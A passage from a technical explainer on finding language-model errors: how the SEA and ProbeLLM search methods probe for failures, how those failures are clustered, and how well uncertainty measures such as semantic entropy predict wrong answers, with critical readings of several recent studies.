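Some source errors turn out to be dead ends, where the model fails on one paragraph but copes with those around it. SEA prunes them with a score called the cumulative error. If D(p) is the set of paragraphs that the search reached from source error p, directly or through later steps, and T(v) is the target model's error rate on paragraph v, then

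cumulative error of p = the mean of T(v) over all v in D(p).

SEA stops searching around p if this mean falls below 0.5. Suppose a paragraph about a minor sculptor's exhibitions led to three others, with error rates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4, so SEA stops using the sculptor paragraph as a starting point, though the errors found on it still count as discoveries.

The published definition is not entirely clear about what D(p) contains. Song and colleagues describe links only from one source error to another. Every source error has an error rate above 0.5, so taken literally, this description means the mean could never fall below the threshold. The working version presumably either counts all the paragraphs the search retrieved, as in the example, or drops source errors that led to no others. Either would remove dead ends.

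### What SEA found, and against what

Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each run had 20 rounds of 40 paragraphs, with 25 questions per paragraph, for a total of 20,000 questions per model. Writing the questions cost between $28 and $33. Answering them cost between 35 cents for GPT-4o-mini and $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers and wrote about 980 tokens per multiple-choice question. The whole run cost between $29 and $77 per model, or less than half a cent per question.

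In the comparison with AutoBencher, each method used GPT-4o to generate 2,000 questions. The target models' mean error rate was 0.38 on SEA's questions and 0.30 on AutoBencher's, a gap of eight percentage points that Song and colleagues report as 26.7% more errors. SEA found more errors in every model, including DeepSeek-V3, where the rates were 0.42 and 0.26.

However, all the models answered the same AutoBencher questions, whereas SEA searched separately for each model. Some of SEA's lead may therefore come from tailoring the questions to each model, and AutoBencher might have done better if it had run once per model. When Song and colleagues gave models the questions SEA had found for other models, most did well on those found for GPT-4o and struggled with those found for DeepSeek-V3, so a set's difficulty evidently depends on which model the questions were found for.

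Song and colleagues also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as ACD on the same budget, but the two counts use different units. For ACD they counted failed tasks, and for SEA they counted source errors, which are paragraphs where the model got more than half of 25 questions wrong. A task that ACD generates could be as broad as "put historical events in order", and a model's failure at it might correspond to a hundred Wikipedia paragraphs or to none, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more SEA found. The claim that SEA's cost per error was 599 times lower has the same flaw because it relies on the same counts. Even with matching units, a test of factual recall would favour SEA because it can look things up in Wikipedia.

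### ProbeLLM's two search trees

After a failure, a tester can try variants of the same question or move to a new subject. SEA always searches close to errors it has already found. ProbeLLM splits its budget between the two options and adjusts the split as results come in.

Huang and colleagues, who developed ProbeLLM, define its aim as maximising the sum of min(nₖ, m) over the K failure modes a search finds, where nₖ is the number of failure cases in the k-th mode and m is a cap. If m = 5, forty leap-day errors of one mode add only 5 to the sum, while five errors in each of eight modes add 40. ProbeLLM doesn't maximise this sum directly, though. The rule that steers its search counts failures whether or not they are of a new kind.

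The search starts by collecting some benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong. These become the first nodes of two trees. In the Macro tree, the generator receives a sample of earlier questions, chosen to represent the subjects already covered, and must write a question on a different subject. In the Micro tree, it makes a small change to a known question, such as swapping a name or a quantity. The generator can run Python code and search the web to work out the right answers. Each new question becomes a child of the one that prompted it, so each tree records which questions led to further failures.

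To choose where to expand the tree, ProbeLLM gives each child v of a node u the score

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

N(v) is the number of new tests the search has generated through v, and E(v) is the number of those tests the target model failed, so the first term is the failure rate so far. The second term is large for a child the search has rarely tried, and the exploration weight β sets how much this term counts. Suppose the search has visited the parent 20 times, and two of its children have the following records.

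| Child | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.62 |

With the larger weight, the search tries B, because B's true failure rate is still very uncertain after only two tests. It stays with A under the smaller weight, and the choice switches at a weight of about 0.15.

A rarely tried child can lose its advantage after one more try. If the search tries B with β = 0.5 and the target model passes, B's record becomes one failure in three tries and its score drops to 0.84. A's score rises slightly to 0.88 because the parent now has one more visit, and the search returns to A. If the target model fails instead, B's score rises to 1.17 and the search stays with B. ProbeLLM chooses between the Macro and Micro trees in the same way, so a tree that yields more failures gets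 more of the budget.

### ProbeLLM's error rates and costs

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 target models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the generator. They started from five benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They gave each model 100 generated tests per benchmark. The table gives the search error rates.

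| Target model | Developer | Mean error rate | Lowest and highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | OpenAI | 37% | 31–46% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | xAI | 40% | 35–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 42% | 36–46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 44% | 38–54% |
| Devstral | Mistral AI | 50% | 44–66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 59% | 50–68% |
| Ministral-14B | Mistral AI | 65% | 62–70% |
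| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 66% | 52–78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 67% | 56–76% |
| OLMo-3-7B | AI2 | 69% | 64–76% |
| Granite-4.0 | IBM | 74% | 68–83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 80% | 71–90% |

Each benchmark figure comes from only 100 tests, so differences of a few points mean little. In a separate run on successive OpenAI models, the mean error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, to 29% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

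The error rate also depends on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the tests written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 56% of those written by Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and a small Mistral model also failed Llama's tests more often. Huang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ProbeLLM works with different question generators. But it would be surprising if the older model wrote harder questions, and Llama may instead get more of its own answer keys wrong. A later section examines how often answer keys are wrong.

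The ProbeLLM paper compares its method with AutoDetect (2024), an earlier method that also looks for recurring weaknesses, but only on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most errors in the table. Llama's error rate was higher on ProbeLLM's inputs than on AutoDetect's for all five benchmarks, with gaps ranging from 19 percentage points on MMLU to 44 on MBPP. Averaged over the five, the error rate was 80% with ProbeLLM and 50% with AutoDetect.

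AutoDetect had less opportunity to adapt in this comparison. Each run began with a few benchmark questions. A language model then summarised the low-scoring answers into topics, and the generator wrote three harder questions on each topic. AutoDetect ran 200 times, each time starting from scratch and stopping after at most three rounds, including the benchmark round. ProbeLLM carried its results forward through all 100 tests on a benchmark. A version of AutoDetect that kept the results of earlier runs might have narrowed the gap.

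A ProbeLLM test cost 5 to 10 cents on average, at the upper estimate, and used 2,900 to 5,700 tokens to write the question, work out the answer, run the target model and judge its response. All 500 tests for one model cost less than $50. SEA's cost per question is much lower, at 0.2 cents for GPT-4o, because 25 questions share each paragraph. A new paragraph costs about 5 cents, much the same as a ProbeLLM test.

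### From failure cases to failure modes

A search like this leaves the tester with several hundred failure cases, too many to look for patterns by reading each one. ProbeLLM groups them by type of error. It has GPT-5.2 compare each wrong answer with the right one and describe the mistake, then embeds the question and description together so that cases with similar errors are closer to each other. Embedding the questions alone would group the cases by subject.

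A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of cases and leaves cases outside these groups unassigned. The tester doesn't have to set the number of clusters in advance. For each cluster, a language model reads a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, then describes the failure mode. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model got right.

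These correct answers keep the description of the failures from being too broad. If the date assistant's failures all involve February, a language model might describe them as a problem with February in general. But the assistant correctly gives 13 days for the interval from 20 February to 5 March 2027. It gets the same question wrong for 2028, which suggests the problem is leap years.

One failure mode that ProbeLLM described is in database design. The target model splits information about books and authors into separate tables, as good practice requires, but then puts the author's name back into the book table. It also writes validity rules that refer to other tables, which most database systems don't allow. The description suggests that the model makes these errors because it copies common templates without checking whether they meet the stated requirements. This cause is a guess by the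 language model that wrote the description, and the clustering doesn't test it.

Many failures don't end up in any cluster. Huang and colleagues report that ProbeLLM left 31.7% of failures unclustered for Grok-4.1-fast, 37.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 37.5% for Ministral-14B, 45.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDetect left 60.9% unclustered and PAIR, a method designed to refine single prompts, left 77.2%. Huang and colleagues treat a low share as a sign of cleaner results, but ProbeLLM has a built-in advantage on this measure because its Micro tree is designed to write near-copies of failed questions, which form dense groups.

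There is better evidence that failures in the same cluster are similar. Five annotators looked at sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They may sometimes have recognized it by its subject instead of its error, since the embedding still contains the question.

The boundaries between clusters are less certain. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with different settings for the minimum cluster size and the required density. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, across four target models. They call this stable, but at the lower end almost half of the settings separate a typical pair. An exact count of failure modes, such as 11, may therefore depend on the settings used.

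The number of clusters is also a poor measure of how varied a model's failures are. Across the 12 models, it rose with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.86. Weaker models may fail in more diverse ways, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but they also had more failures to cluster, because every model was given the same number of tests.

### Do failures lie near other failures?

SEA and ProbeLLM's Micro tree both rely on the assumption that an input similar to a known failure is more likely to fail than one chosen at random. If that were false, testing similar inputs after finding a failure would waste queries.

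The clearest support comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues removed parts of SEA and tested it on four models. The error rate climbed from round to round when SEA used similar paragraphs, but barely rose when it used random ones. Pruning raised the error rate further after the first few rounds. GPT-4o wrote the questions in every version, so the difference must come from which paragraphs SEA chose.

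ProbeLLM's results are harder to interpret because both of the methods it beat also adapt to the target model. A strong generator with web search might get high error rates without any feedback. *SecProbe* (2026), which writes cybersecurity tasks for AI agents, did compare guided with unguided writing. Starting from the same 150 tasks, it reached a set level of precision after 244 accepted tasks when earlier results guided the writing, and after 328 when the tasks were random. But SecProbe aims to measure an agent's ability, so this result shows that feedback can reduce the number of tests needed and doesn't show whether failures cluster.

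In their theory, Huang and colleagues assume that every failure has a neighbourhood where each input fails with probability at least q. The chance that n independent variants from this neighbourhood include at least one more failure is then at least 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.2 and ten variants, this lower bound is 89%. The result depends entirely on the assumption, for which they cite earlier research on systematic errors. It also applies only to finding a second failure, which could have a different cause from the first.

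ProbeLLM's selection rule favours whichever tree yields more failures, so the way it divided its tests is indirect evidence of which tree found failures more often. On HellaSwag, the Macro tree received 56% to 82% of the tests across all 12 target models, so new subjects seem to have produced failures at least as often as small variations did. On MBPP, the Micro tree received the larger share for seven of the 12. Nearness to a known failure may therefore be a better guide to programming errors than to common-sense errors. However, each run had only 100 tests, and the exploration term pushes the shares towards an even split.

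Even where nearness to earlier errors helps, it predicts failures only loosely. Song and colleagues took 4,402 paragraphs from a longer SEA run on GPT-4o and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from each paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would get most of the questions about it wrong. BERT was right 66% of the time, and a larger version reached 68%. The test was hard because SEA had chosen most of these paragraphs for their resemblance to earlier errors, and BERT had to tell the failures from the successes among them.

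Nearby failures may also have little in common except that the facts are obscure. The examples that Song and colleagues print include errors about the venue of a 2007 exhibition, the art space that showed a particular artist in 2019 and the year a scholar received his doctorate. One minor artist's list of exhibitions resembles another's, and a model's training data probably contains little text about either. SEA can collect thousands of such errors, which show gaps in the model's knowledge but not necessarily a flaw in its reasoning.

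A search that looks near known failures can also miss whole groups of other failures. SEA picks only its first 40 paragraphs at random, and these determine where it searches afterwards. If a weak area makes up 1% of Wikipedia, the first batch has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of missing it, and SEA can then reach it only through a chain of similar paragraphs. ProbeLLM's Macro tree reduces this risk, but it can only reach subjects that the generator proposes.

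Failures surrounded by correct answers are harder still. Suppose the date assistant treats every fourth year as a leap year, although most century years are exceptions. It will get an interval across the end of February 1900 wrong, but it will be right about 1896, 1904 and 2000, which were all leap years. Between 1800 and 2199, it fails only on 1800, 1900 and 2100. A Micro search that swaps in other years from this range at random has less than a 1% chance per try of hitting another failure, so it would soon classify 1900 as an isolated error. A person who guessed the cause would next try another century year, such as 2100.

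The same cause can also produce failures that look unrelated. Misreading "5/3" as 3 May leads to mistakes with invoices, flight bookings and medical records, but the questions that expose these mistakes are far apart in an embedding. ProbeLLM's error descriptions might cluster the mistakes together, but only after the search has found each one separately.

ProbeLLM's unclustered failures are a good place to look for such cases. Some will be unclustered only because the search never tried similar inputs, and others because the model handles similar inputs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 150 unclustered failures, so a tester could write ten variants of each for at most $150 and see which ones fail again.

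## How well does a model's own uncertainty predict its errors?

Searches that start from known failures have trouble finding isolated ones, such as the date assistant's error about February 1900. The target model's uncertainty can help find these because it doesn't depend on earlier failures. If the assistant's uncertainty is higher for 1900 than for 1896, a tester can sort its logged answers by uncertainty and check the least certain ones first. This works only if the wrong answers tend to be the uncertain ones, and some ways of measuring uncertainty take more work than they save in checking.

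### From token probabilities to probes

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and before each token it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The simplest uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of this probability:

U = −ln p(answer | question).

If the date assistant writes an answer in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684 and U is 0.38. Longer answers tend to score higher because they multiply more probabilities, so a common variant divides U by the number of tokens. Another variant, mean token entropy, also accounts for the tokens the model didn't choose. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more options.

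These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities they are based on. But the tester needs access to those probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The scores also depend on how an answer is worded. A model may put nearly all its probability on one answer but split it between "14 days", "fourteen days" and "two weeks", so that each version looks improbable.

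Agreement measures compare meanings instead. The tester asks the same question about ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. A small language model usually does the grouping, and it treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups:

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose the assistant answers the leap-day question ten times and gives 13 six times, 14 three times and 15 once. Then

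SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30. If the assistant gives 13 all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers. Many implementations weight each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers instead of counting them, so they need access to those probabilities too.

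Other agreement measures summarise the same ten answers differently. The simplest counts the groups, which gives 3 here. Deg is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the average is (36 + 9 + 1)/100, so Deg is 0.54. EigV is calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. It is also 3 here, but it can fall between whole numbers when answers partly overlap in meaning.

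A tester can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model can state a number, or the tester can ask whether the answer is true and use the probability the model assigns to the token "True", called P(True). Finally, a tester can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

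| Measure | Extra work for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Agreement, including semantic entropy | About ten more answers, with up to 45 pairs to compare | Text only, if the tester counts answers |
| Stated confidence | One more short question | Text only |
| P(True) | One more short question | Token probabilities |
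| Probe | Almost none after training | Activations and a set of marked answers |

Hybrid measures combine several of these. CoCoA, for example, multiplies a token-probability score by the average difference in meaning between the model's answer and the other answers it gives when asked the same question repeatedly.

### What the grades mean for a tester

Researchers most often grade uncertainty measures by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give right answers higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones.

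The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is based on how much accuracy improves when a user discards the most uncertain answers. The grader rejects answers in order of uncertainty, plots the accuracy of the rest, and takes the area A under that curve. The ratio compares this area with the areas for random rejection and for a perfect order that rejects every wrong answer first:

PRR = (A_measure − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

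Suppose a model gives ten answers, and the two wrong ones are the second and fourth most uncertain. There are 16 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong one is more uncertain in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. For the PRR, suppose the grader rejects up to five answers, starting with the most uncertain. Accuracy starts at 80% and becomes 78%, 88%, 86%, 100% and 100% after successive rejections. Rejecting the wrong answers first would give 89% and then 100% four times, while rejecting at random would keep accuracy at 80% on average. The gains over 80% add up to 51 percentage points for the uncertainty order and 89 for the perfect order, so the PRR, which is their ratio, is 0.57.

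Neither grade depends on calibration. A model that always overstates its confidence by 20 percentage points ranks its answers just as well as one that doesn't.

The number of errors a tester finds also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, and the tester checks every output above some level of uncertainty. If that includes 60% of the errors (30) and 10% of the 950 correct outputs (95), the tester checks 125 outputs, and 24% of them are errors. Finding 30 errors by checking outputs at random would take about 600 checks. The other 20 errors are among the 875 outputs the tester never checks.

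As a yes-or-no score, this flag has an AUROC of 0.75, which would stay the same if errors were much rarer. But with ten errors in 10,000 outputs, the flag would catch six and wrongly mark 999 correct outputs, so only 0.6% of the flagged outputs would be errors. Because the flag catches 60% of errors and wrongly marks 10% of correct outputs, errors can be at most six times as common among flagged outputs as among all outputs.

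An uncertainty measure is also only worth using if it takes less work than the checks it saves. In the first example, the flag saves 475 checks. If it relies on ten repeated answers for each output, the target model has to produce 10,000 extra answers, or about 21 for every check saved. That is worthwhile if an expert does the checking, but not if a calendar program does.

### Which measures rank errors best?

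*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty measures on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and 164 short programming problems (HumanEval). It tested four small open models (one to four billion parameters) and one large model, DeepSeek-V3, and scored each measure on seven metrics, including AUROC. When the small models answered without writing out their reasoning, Deg and EigV had the best average rank.

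That ranking leaves out DeepSeek-V3, for which the results differ. The table shows AUROC for the largest of the small Llama models and for DeepSeek-V3. BSDetector combines both agreement and the model's own assessment of its answer.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B: trivia | Maths | Code | DeepSeek-V3: trivia | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigV | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
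| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Answer probability | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| BSDetector | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

On trivia, EigV ranks the small model's errors well but the large model's hardly better than chance. Ou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the uncertainty measures do better on average with DeepSeek-V3 than with the small models on trivia and maths. Their average partly reflects DeepSeek-V3's greater accuracy, because it includes scores that rise when a model gets more answers right. AUROC is a better guide than this average for finding errors.

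None of these measures works well on code. Agreement may be harder to judge because two programs can look different and do the same thing. With only 164 problems, differences of five points could also be due to chance.

Letting a model reason before it answers made agreement between its answers a better predictor of errors on trivia and maths. For Qwen3-1.7B on trivia, EigV's AUROC rose from 0.70 without written reasoning to 0.84 with it. On code, the measures' ranking scores fell slightly with reasoning.

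A second comparison, *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), used mostly larger models, from Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It tested 16 measures on factual questions with one right answer. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.589 and plain answer probability 0.580. A tester who can see token probabilities would have gained almost nothing here by generating repeated answers. In the Llama results above, semantic entropy scored much higher than answer probability on trivia, so the benefit of repeated answers evidently varies with the model and the questions.

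Eccentricity, another agreement measure, did about as well as most of the others in Goloburda and colleagues' tests, but in Ou and colleagues' tests its AUROC on trivia for Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.26. Reversing the measure's sign would raise that to 0.74, so the low score is more likely due to an error in how the measure was applied than to a lack of information. Its low place in the overall ranking therefore means little.

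Stated confidence is the measure whose ability to predict errors varies most between models. Its PRR was 0.855 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.437 for Google's Gemma-3-12B. A capable model may judge its own answers well enough to make stated confidence the best measure, and it takes little compute. However, GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong, so its high PRR is based on few errors.

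### Ambiguous questions mislead the measures in two ways

Most questions in such comparisons have one right answer, but many of the questions people actually ask don't. Goloburda and colleagues built their 539 questions into sets of three to study the difference. They started from questions with a list of right answers. GPT-5 rewrote each in three ways, and human annotators corrected the results:

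- One version has a single right answer.
- A second version asks for any one item from the list, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
- A third version leaves out something essential, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the right response is to ask which building.

The table gives the PRR averaged over the five models. Semantic density, a hybrid measure, estimates how much of the probability of the repeated answers belongs to those close in meaning to the answer being tested.

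| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density is the best of all 16 measures in the first column, but falls behind plain answer probability in the other three.

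A model can look more uncertain than it is when a question has several right answers. If N answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly between them, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty score of ln N. For example, there are 24 correct answers if the date assistant is asked to name a leap year between 2001 and 2099. With its probability split evenly between them, it would score 3.18 even though all 24 are correct, and its answers would rarely agree if the question were repeated.

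Uncertainty scores are too low when questions are vague. The five models Goloburda and colleagues tested asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and three never did. They picked one reading of the question and answered it, often consistently and with high probability. These answers had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers, so a tester looking for high uncertainty would tend to skip them. The study left out reasoning models, which might notice more of the missing information.

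Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty measures that work well on unambiguous questions come close to random guessing on ambiguous ones. They also prove that measures based on agreement are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

For example, suppose an assistant is asked "How many days is it from Monday to Friday?" and answers four half the time and five half the time. If both answers are acceptable, it has nothing to learn. If the question adds that both end days count, only five is right, and an assistant that gives the same mix of answers is wrong half the time. No measure computed from agreement among the answers can tell these cases apart, because the answers can be identical in both. Goloburda and colleagues probably found a smaller loss partly because they accepted any valid answer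 as correct and tested how well the measures predicted errors rather than epistemic uncertainty.

### Correcting for ambiguity

If agreement can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, information about the question might. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. They then trained two error predictors, one for unambiguous questions and one for ambiguous ones, and blended their predictions:

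predicted error = (1 − a) × unambiguous predictor + a × ambiguous predictor.

For comparison, they trained a single error predictor with no information about ambiguity, and a version of the blend that set *a* to a label of 0 or 1 instead of the classifier's estimate. People had labelled the questions in AmbigQA, a set of real search queries, and a language model had labelled those in TriviaQA. The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-14B. Semantic energy resembles semantic entropy but uses the model's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. Mutual information here reflects how much the model's answers depend on earlier answers placed in the prompt.

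| Questions and measure | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, semantic energy | 0.392 | 0.460 | 0.520 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

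Correcting for estimated ambiguity improves some measures by more than ten points. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has may reasonably answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. A variant of the correction method that adjusts the error score for ambiguity lowered this to almost zero.

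Ambiguity probably doesn't account for all of the gain, though. Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was meant to reproduce. For mutual information on TriviaQA, the labels made no useful difference, but the estimate added 36 points. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the classifier relies on signs of the target model's uncertainty, so its estimate contains information about errors that a single measure lacks. This would also explain why the estimate adds only one or two points when the predictor already uses all six measures.

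The human labels in AmbigQA better isolate the contribution of ambiguity. Using them improves error prediction by five points for semantic entropy, seven for semantic energy, and two for all six measures combined. Even these figures may be too high, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same questions they used for the results.

On a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, telling the predictor which questions were ambiguous raised its PRR from about 0.5 to 0.97 with all six measures. The gain came from the scoring, which accepted both yes and no as right for the ambiguous questions, so the model couldn't get them wrong.

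### Mistakes by the judge change the grades

Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to grade an uncertainty measure, so a judge's mistakes distort the grade. Take the 1,000 outputs with 50 errors again, and suppose a judge randomly misclassifies 4% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones. It marks 48 wrong answers and 38 right ones as wrong, so 44% of the answers it marks wrong are actually right. The measured AUROC of a good uncertainty measure would then fall from 0.90 to about 0.72, and that of a poor one only from 0.60 to about 0.56. With 500 errors instead of 50, the good measure's AUROC would fall only to 0.87. Judges therefore have to be more accurate when the model rarely errs.

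Automated judges, which mark a model's answers, don't make mistakes at random. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge, but only 14 of those checked the judge against people. Its own experiment had four small models answer 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA. Both human annotators and several automated judges marked the answers. Some of the automated judges were language models, and others measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer.

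The experiment covered seven uncertainty measures and 12 combinations of model and question type. The table shows how much the AUROC changed on average when an automated judge replaced the human one. "Best" and "worst" are the measures that ranked first and last under human judgement. Ilia and Aziz sorted the judges by F1, a score for how well each judge identified the answers that people had marked as right.

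| Quality of judge | Best measure | Worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bad (below 0.3) | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Bad judges can reverse the ranking of uncertainty measures. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, the entropy of the answer distribution was the worst of the seven measures, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the bad judges, its AUROC rose to about 0.96 and it usually ranked first, while the measure that was truly best fell from 0.82 to about 0.71. Answer length may be responsible, since earlier work cited by Ilia and Aziz found that it biases both judges and uncertainty measures. A judge that requires an exact match tends to reject long answers, and long answers also have high entropy, so entropy appears to predict errors when it is only predicting length.

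Part of the drop for the best measures is probably a selection effect. With 100 questions per combination, the top measure usually ranks first partly by luck, so it would lose some of its lead under any other set of judgements. But luck can't explain why the drop grows so much as the judges get worse.

Judges with similar F1 scores produced different rankings of the measures. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to collect human judgements for a sample of answers and grade the measures against both the human judgements and the judge's. A fairly small sample was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

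The studies described above differ in how reliably they identify errors. Goloburda and colleagues had people check GPT-5's judgements and found at least 98% agreement for each kind of question. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' study, one automated judge accepted 53% of Qwen3-14B's answers to AmbigQA, and another accepted 33%. The stricter judge rejected "2001" when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year". The PRR figures for correcting ambiguity are based on this judge, so some of the "errors" the method learned to predict may be correct answers worded differently.

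### Errors that the model repeats every time

Even with a perfect judge, measures based on agreement would miss some errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives a wrong answer and then gives an equivalent answer in all of 15 further attempts. Self-consistent errors are one kind of confident error. The assistant's answer of 13 to the leap-day question would be an example if it gave that answer every time.

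Asking the model more times doesn't help, because more attempts only give a more precise estimate of how often it gives each answer. If the model answers 13 with a probability of 0.95, all 15 further answers will be 13 about 46% of the time, and a thousand attempts would reveal that it sometimes gives other answers. If it always answers 13, a thousand attempts will all return 13 whether or not that is right. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current measures capture how consistent a model's answers are with one another, not whether they are correct.

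Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 30 self-consistent errors and 70 inconsistent ones, and a larger model makes 30 and 20, the self-consistent share doubles from 30% to 60%. This may be why agreement did so poorly on trivia with DeepSeek-V3, although Ou and colleagues didn't count that model's self-consistent errors.

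If the answer key is wrong, a good model that gives the right answer every time will be marked wrong every time, which looks just like a self-consistent error. Larger models don't remove such cases, so they could contribute to the flat trend, but they probably don't account for most of it. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If most of those errors came from wrong keys, the overlap should be higher, because two good models would usually give the same right answer.

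The next table compares how well different measures detect the two kinds of error. Tan and colleagues built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, one in which all of them were self-consistent errors and one in which none were. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Measure | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
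|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly in the right-hand column. If every error has an entropy of zero, no error can have higher entropy than a correct answer, and any correct answer that varies even slightly has higher entropy than all the errors. The decline of the other measures is more informative, because they don't depend on repeated answers. Answer probability falls almost to chance, so the models usually assign high probabilities to these errors as well as repeating them.

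### How training can make errors more confident

Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may contribute. Simple arithmetic shows how one kind of later training could make a model confident in wrong answers it was previously unsure about.

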